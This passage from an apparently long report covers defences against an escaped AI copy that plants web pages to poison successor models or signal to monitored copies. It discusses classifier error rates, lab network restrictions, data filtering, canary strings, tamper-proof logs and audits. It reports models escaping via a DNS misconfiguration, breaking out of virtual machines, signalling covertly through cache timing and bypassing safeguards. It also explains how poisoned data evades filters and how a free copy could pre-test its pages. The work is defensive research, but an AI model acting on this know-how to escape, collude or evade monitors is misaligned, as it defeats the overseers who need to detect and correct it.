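Staff would get about 1,000 alerts, at most one of them for the planted page. The chance that a given alert is real is 0.9/1,000.9, or about 0.09%. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, and there would still be a 10% chance that the filter had missed the planted page.

False alarms matter less if software withholds each suspicious page automatically. The agents would lose one harmless page in a thousand, which most users wouldn't notice. But a developer that wants to know whether an uncontrolled copy exists needs someone to examine the alerts. A reviewer who has already dismissed 600 harmless pages might easily dismiss one the copy wrote, especially if it looks like a dull article about old radios.

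A second classifier with the same error rates would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about one, provided its errors were independent of the first's. The expected number of true detections would fall only from 0.9 to 0.81, so nearly half of the remaining alerts would be real. In practice, two classifiers trained on similar attacks tend to make similar mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

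Knowing when pages last changed can also reduce false alarms. Suppose only 5% of the pages are new or have changed since the earliest date an uncontrolled copy could have existed. Software can skip the other 95%, which leaves about 50 false alarms and the same 90% chance of catching the planted page. This requires reliable dates, such as those from the operator's own earlier crawls.

Planting more pages makes the free copy easier to discover but harder to block completely. Suppose it plants 20 pages and the classifier catches each one 90% of the time, with independent errors. The classifier would catch all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), though it would almost certainly catch at least one. A reviewer who understood what that page was could discover the free copy, but any page that got through could still reach a monitored copy willing to cooperate.

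### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After its 2026 incidents, OpenAI relied heavily on network restrictions. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters for all jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job which could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

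The later technical report describes more lasting rules. OpenAI is limiting its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk jobs are barred from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system, and can use only a cached service for specific workflows. Other research jobs are allowed to use that service only case by case, including to fetch live pages. Separate firewalls enforce these limits so that a compromised job can't open a new connection.

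OpenAI also built an "offline world", an indexed collection of cached web pages where agents can practise browsing, searching and using applications. On 20 September a model found a way out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

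On 23 October, OpenAI described the new arrangement in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company plans to train frontier models without live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't specified those safeguards.

OpenAI had its own agents attack the new defences. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding it from monitors, but they escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to isolate them from the computers they run on. They also found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. A text filter would not detect this, but a free copy running elsewhere couldn't use the method because the agents must share hardware. OpenAI says it has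 fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual machines and added checks for such collaboration.

Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations in October, and stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline. It also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. The updated tools blocked all the cases the company had reported, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, but this is little evidence of how they would handle new ones.

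The main purpose of these changes is to stop models from harming outside systems. They also keep out planted data as a side effect, but how well they do this depends on when the companies collected the cached pages. If OpenAI adds new pages to its offline world, text written by an uncontrolled copy could enter with them.

The restrictions also apply mainly to training and evaluation. OpenAI's post says these research settings differ from the ones in which customers use its released models. Dots, for example, work across whichever apps the customer connects. Many deployed models therefore still read new text from outsiders, so an uncontrolled copy would have more chances to reach them than to reach a model in training.

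### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many jobs involving its Astra model were still on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Smaller companies might find that hard to afford.

Complete separation from the internet would be harder. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. He isn't convinced that the security benefits would justify this if one company did it alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer says that training runs need many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers keep changing the environments. OpenAI's cached web avoids some of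 these difficulties, and the company says that training and "most evaluation" don't need the live internet. It is not yet clear whether models trained this way will be as good at using the real web.

For deployed agents, the cost depends on how recent their information has to be.

| Job | Can it do without live sources? | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, testing or reviewing code in an existing project | Mostly, with local copies of packages and manuals | New versions and recent bug reports |
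| Analysing an archive, contract or fixed dataset | Yes | Very little, but outsiders may have written the files |
| Reviewing established research | Mostly, with a dated collection | The newest papers, corrections and retractions |
| Updating packages or repairing new security holes | No | The information the job depends on |
| Following news, prices or changes in the law | No | The information the job depends on |
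| Answering mail and support tickets | No | The messages it is supposed to answer |

Coding agents can often work offline because many projects already specify the exact versions of the packages they use. An operator can copy those packages and their manuals into a local store, and the agent can work from it for weeks. But a store frozen in May won't contain the patch for a security hole found in June. Delaying the patch leaves the project open to ordinary attackers, who are a more immediate danger than an uncontrolled copy of the model. Staff could approve urgent updates one by one, or a separate service could fetch them and check their signatures.

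Research agents lose more, but they don't need live access for every page. An agent could use a snapshot for background reading and send a separate reader to the live web only for facts that have to be current. In the earlier example with one planted page in every 100,000, an agent that read 200,000 live pages had an 86% chance of reading at least one planted page. If it read 95% of those pages from a snapshot made before the free copy existed, it would read only 10,000 live pages, and the chance would fall to about 10%. The real reduction could be smaller, because recent pages are more likely than old ones to contain the free copy's text.

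A model that answers mail has to read what strangers have just written, so neither a snapshot nor a strict list of senders would work for most companies. The operator can still limit what the model does with the text, for instance by letting it draft replies but not send them, or look up one customer's order without access to anyone else's.

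## Filtering the data used for training

A filter on a deployed model has to check a page in seconds, while a user waits. Training data can sit in storage for months before a developer uses it, which leaves time for slower checks, and the developer can discard a page without disrupting a user's task. But planted text that gets through can do more harm in training, because it could change every instance of the successor, and the developer might have to train again to remove its effect.

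The table lists the main defences in the order in which data meets them.

| Defence | What it does | Use at large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date or trusted archive | Leaves out text newer than the free copy | Training data always ends somewhere, but no developer appears to have announced a date chosen for this reason |
| Provenance record | Notes where each document came from and when | Developers publish summaries of their sources; a full record is a proposal |
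| Deduplication | Removes repeated text | In use |
| Classifier | Removes text of an unwanted kind | In use for some kinds of content, with few published details |
| Exclusion marker | Lets an author ask developers to leave a document out | Common in published tests; how well developers comply is unclear |
| Tamper-proof log | Preserves a record of what the model trained on | A proposal |
| Audit of the finished model | Looks for signs of tampering in the model itself | In use, though methods vary |

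### Dates and sources

A developer can exclude everything the free copy wrote by training a successor only on pages stored before that copy existed. As with a frozen snapshot, the safe cutoff is the day the developer began training the model that escaped.

The successor would then know nothing about later events unless it looked them up. This gap in knowledge would grow with each new model while the free copy stayed at large. A developer could compromise by using an old archive of the open web and taking newer text only from publishers it has vetted.

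A developer could also use the date of each text to decide how strictly to filter it. Suppose 5% of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens is newer than the safe cutoff date, and a very strict filter wrongly discards a tenth of all harmless text. Filtering the whole dataset would discard about 1.5 trillion harmless tokens, but filtering only the recent part would discard about 75 billion.

Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers record a stable address and a timestamp for every pretraining document. Developers would also record which model wrote each synthetic sample, because of the risk of subliminal learning. That label wouldn't identify the free copy's pages, which would enter the dataset as ordinary web text. But once someone discovered one of its websites, the developer could delete everything from that address and find out which models had already trained on those pages. On a shared site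 such as a forum, the developer couldn't tell the free copy's posts from anyone else's by the address alone.

Developers publish much less detail. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, which does not bypass paywalls or passwords and, "where appropriate", follows website owners' instructions about which pages to skip. If a forum keeps crawlers out, they can't collect comments planted there. A free copy with its own website could let the crawler in.

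### Repeated text

Deduplication software often compares short runs of words. If A and B are the sets of five-word runs in two documents, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two pages each have 100 different runs and share 80 of them, their similarity is 80/120, or about 0.67. The developer chooses a threshold and keeps one document from each group whose similarity exceeds it.

Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among the methods it used on the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another recent model, says deduplication is meant to reduce memorisation. Deduplication also limits crude poisoning, because 250 copies of one page count as a single document. But an uncontrolled copy of a language model could easily write 250 different pages, so deduplication alone is a weak defence against it.

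### Classifiers that removed knowledge

Classifiers have worked well for keeping models from learning a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for biology that could help someone make a weapon, using less dangerous knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each.

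Their software first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, and more than 91% of documents passed without further checks. The strictest version removed the rest, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. This review used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

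The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted learning the subject during 10,000 steps of later training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a smaller effect at Anthropic. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch. Accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%, while the models kept their useful abilities. An unofficial summary of the paper gives the scores as 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. If random guessing scores 25%, filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance,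 which matches the reported 33%.

A filter can also remove single tokens and keep the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as the unwanted subject, on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computing power. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, which is close to medicine, but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. Even a small increase in the rate of labelling errors made token filtering much less effective.

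Rathi and Radford write that most frontier companies already use basic data filtering for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions filters for sexual content and personal data, with detection of individual harms planned for later. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found that no developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of these filters screens for planted data.

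The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists several obstacles, including cost, errors, loss of data quality and the many languages on the web. It also notes that whether text is harmful can depend on context. This is a particular problem with planted data, since an ordinary page about radios may be harmful only because of who wrote it and why.

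### Knowledge, tendencies and triggers

Tendencies may be harder to filter out of training data than facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge. In earlier studies they discuss, removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate after safety training, perhaps because the models had seen too few examples of what to avoid.

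Tice and colleagues' result is more encouraging, since removing most text about AI made their pretrained model choose misaligned actions less often. Rathi and Radford expect their method to work on such tendencies too, but haven't tested it. Neither result shows that a filter could find a few planted documents whose purpose the developer doesn't know.

Backdoors also leave less room for error. A model that sees 1% of the usual medical text learns little medicine, but a simple backdoor seems to need only a fixed number of documents, about 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If a filter catches a fraction t of planted documents and N have to survive, the free copy needs

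N / (1 − t)

documents to reach the filter. With N = 250 and t = 0.999, that is 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They find that the planted text would need to make up only 0.00029% of the data, and conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let too much through.

That percentage makes the attack look easier than it is. A filter that accurate would multiply the necessary effort by a thousand. If 4% of planted comments survived the other steps, as Graf and colleagues' figures suggest for pages that already have comments, the free copy would have to post more than six million comments instead of about six thousand. That would be much easier to notice. The detection rate is the less realistic part of the calculation, since nobody has shown that a filter can catch 99.9% of planted documents when it doesn't know what they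 are meant to teach. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter discards no harmless text, though they acknowledge that a real one would discard a lot.

Even perfectly clean training data wouldn't stop a successor from reading a planted page later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining models, warns that a model may acquire through online retrieval what its developer kept out of training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about the removed subject when a passage with the answer was in their context. A successor that had never trained on the free copy's writing could similarly understand a message it came across while working.

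### A test in which the filters failed

Draganov, Dur and colleagues ran the hardest published test of such filters in *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, since revised). They fine-tuned models on 52,000 examples, each a request with an answer. The answers looked ordinary and short, but models trained on them developed a liking for a target such as Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

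Two different teacher models wrote the datasets, and the effect appeared in student models from several developers. The method doesn't depend on shared weights, so an uncontrolled copy would have no obvious advantage over any other author in using it. Number lists, by contrast, usually transfer a preference well only between models built on the same base model.

The researchers tried 11 defences on the data, including a control that discarded a random 10% of examples. The others included counts of unusual words, judge models that read the examples, a model that paraphrased every answer, and four methods that looked for statistical outliers. The researchers told some of the judges exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted. They also trained a classifier on actual planted examples, which a real defender would rarely have.

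The word counts and judges flagged at most 6% of the planted examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. The judges had caught every planted example from five older attacks, so poor judges alone don't explain the low rate. But the new data had already passed a similar judge before the test, which partly explains why they found so little.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target when the researchers asked for its favourite religion, leader or country after each defence.

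| Target | Random 10% removed | Judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on planted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

No defence worked reliably, but some helped. The researchers call the reductions from paraphrasing marginal, yet paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%. The special classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but did not change the preference for the United Kingdom. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so differences of several percentage points could be due to chance.

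The main datasets consisted entirely of planted examples, unlike a pretraining dataset that contains a few planted web pages. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of planted examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 had about as much effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The same 40% share of a 15-trillion-token dataset would be 6 trillion tokens, more than any free copy could supply. Draganov and colleagues also didn't test pretraining, so their results don't show whether the effect would appear there.

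A more realistic danger is that a developer will fine-tune a model on an entire public instruction dataset uploaded by a stranger. Large developers rely mostly on private data for fine-tuning, but smaller ones often use public collections. Developers can avoid this danger by refusing datasets whose origin nobody can confirm, even if they find nothing suspicious in the examples.

### Exclusion markers

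A canary string is a long random code that an author puts in a document so that developers can search for it and leave the document out of training. Researchers who publish tests for AI models use these codes to keep the answers out of training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, has one.

A canary string works only if authors add it to their pages and developers filter out the pages that contain it. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had entered the model's training data by mistake. An uncontrolled copy would have no reason to mark its own pages, so canary strings can't directly keep those pages out of the training data.

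Canary strings could still help after someone discovers the uncontrolled copy's messages. Investigators who publish the messages could include a canary string in their reports, so that developers can filter those reports out of the next model's training data. Journalists who quote the messages would probably leave the string out, so developers would also need to search for the text of the messages.

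Banerjee and Aarne use the word "canary" for a different check. A developer adds known malicious samples to its incoming data to see whether its filters catch them. If the samples get through, someone may have sabotaged the filters. A free copy outside the company couldn't easily do that, but an employee or a model with inside access might.

### Records that nobody can rewrite

A log of training data is useful only if an attacker can't change it afterwards. One standard method links the entries with hashes. If dᵢ is the i-th batch of training data and H is the hash function, the software stores

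hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, dᵢ).

Changing an old batch changes its hash and every hash after it. If an outside party keeps a copy of the latest hash, even the developer can't rewrite the record unnoticed.

Banerjee and Aarne propose write-once storage, approval by several people for any change to a dataset, regular hash checks, and copies in separate places. They also want a log of every filter and change the developer applies, so investigators can find the step where something went wrong.

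Keeping the data takes relatively little storage. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up roughly 60 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally also keep a snapshot of the model after every training step, but they expect this to need too much storage for now. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would require 200,000 terabytes.

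Like a log of what a deployed model reads, this record lets the developer trace a planted page once someone identifies it, but doesn't block the page. If the developer has a clean snapshot of the model from before it trained on that page, they might be able to restart training from there instead of from the beginning.

### Audits of the finished model

Developers can also look for the effects of planted data in the model itself. In a black-box audit, they give the model prompts and examine its answers, while in a white-box audit they examine its weights and internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running both at every major stage of training and keeping signed records of which tests each version passed.

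They consider black-box audits unlikely to find even basic backdoors. Forethought thinks such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, though this may change as models get better at hiding things. The two may disagree partly because they have different kinds of behaviour in mind. An auditor has a good chance of seeing a loyalty that is always active, but can easily miss one that needs a trigger.

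Draganov and colleagues' results fit that explanation. When they questioned models directly about their preferences, a judge model found something odd in 100% of evaluations of models with the ordinary planted preference, compared with 30% for the clean control. Writing the beginning of an answer and letting the model continue it gave mixed results. Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model, hardly distinguished the affected models from the control. Direct questioning and prewritten beginnings worked much less well on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

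The 30% rate for the clean model means that an odd answer is weak evidence by itself. The finding is convincing because of the contrast with the clean model. A developer has a clean model for comparison if the suspected data entered during fine-tuning, but would have to train one if the data entered during pretraining. It could instead compare the successor with the previous model, but the two would also differ in many harmless ways.

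Banerjee and Aarne say that white-box audits can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss. One method Draganov and colleagues consider promising is to compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They didn't test it on their own models, so nobody yet knows whether it would have caught this attack.

### Forethought's three plans

Forethought sorts the research on these defences into three plans, according to how much a company secures.

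| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents anyone from replacing a widely used model or its standing instructions | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Under plan A, the company can filter the recorded data before training, search it during an audit, or both. Under plan B, auditors can examine only the finished model, and Forethought expects that this eventually won't be enough. Under plan C, an attacker could skip poisoning and replace the model with a disloyal one. The note's author suspects that frontier companies were in this position in January 2026, but thinks they will more likely than not have adopted plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic.

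A free copy outside the company couldn't replace the model without breaking in or getting inside help. For planted web pages, the important difference between plan A and the other two is therefore the record of training data. Without that record, a developer that discovered the free copy's website might not be able to tell whether the successor had trained on its pages.

Forethought wants protected data records and audits of the finished model, and doubts that any single defence is enough. Banerjee and Aarne agree, but they draw on Forethought's note, so their view isn't fully independent. Forethought's main practical proposal is to run experiments in which one team plants data and another tries to detect it. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise such exercises, write voluntary security standards, fund research, and set up a centre where companies and security agencies can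 share information about attacks.

### An attacker who knows the filter

In Forethought's proposed experiments, the defenders first commit to their methods, and the attackers then get increasing help until they succeed. That help can include unlimited attempts against the actual filter. If the experiments show that repeated attempts are decisive, Forethought suggests that companies also keep details of their filters within a small group.

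Banerjee and Aarne treat keeping the filter's design secret as part of normal security. They suggest separating the teams that work on different filters, so that no ordinary employee understands the whole system. They admit that this could slow the work, make the filters worse and give a few people a lot of power. They are mainly concerned about insiders and foreign intelligence services that might steal the design.

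A free copy would normally have less information than such a thief, because it can't test its pages on a private filter. But if the developer uses the monitored model itself to judge the training data, the free copy could run nearly the same check on its own pages, because it has the same weights and lacks only the exact instructions. A smaller classifier trained on that model's judgements would reveal less, but might still miss many of the same things. Developers have reasons to use their best models for this work, because good labels matter so much. Rathi and Radford, for instance, used Claude Sonnet 4 to label some of the examples for their classifiers. A developer that suspects a free copy exists should therefore have at least one unrelated model check the same data.
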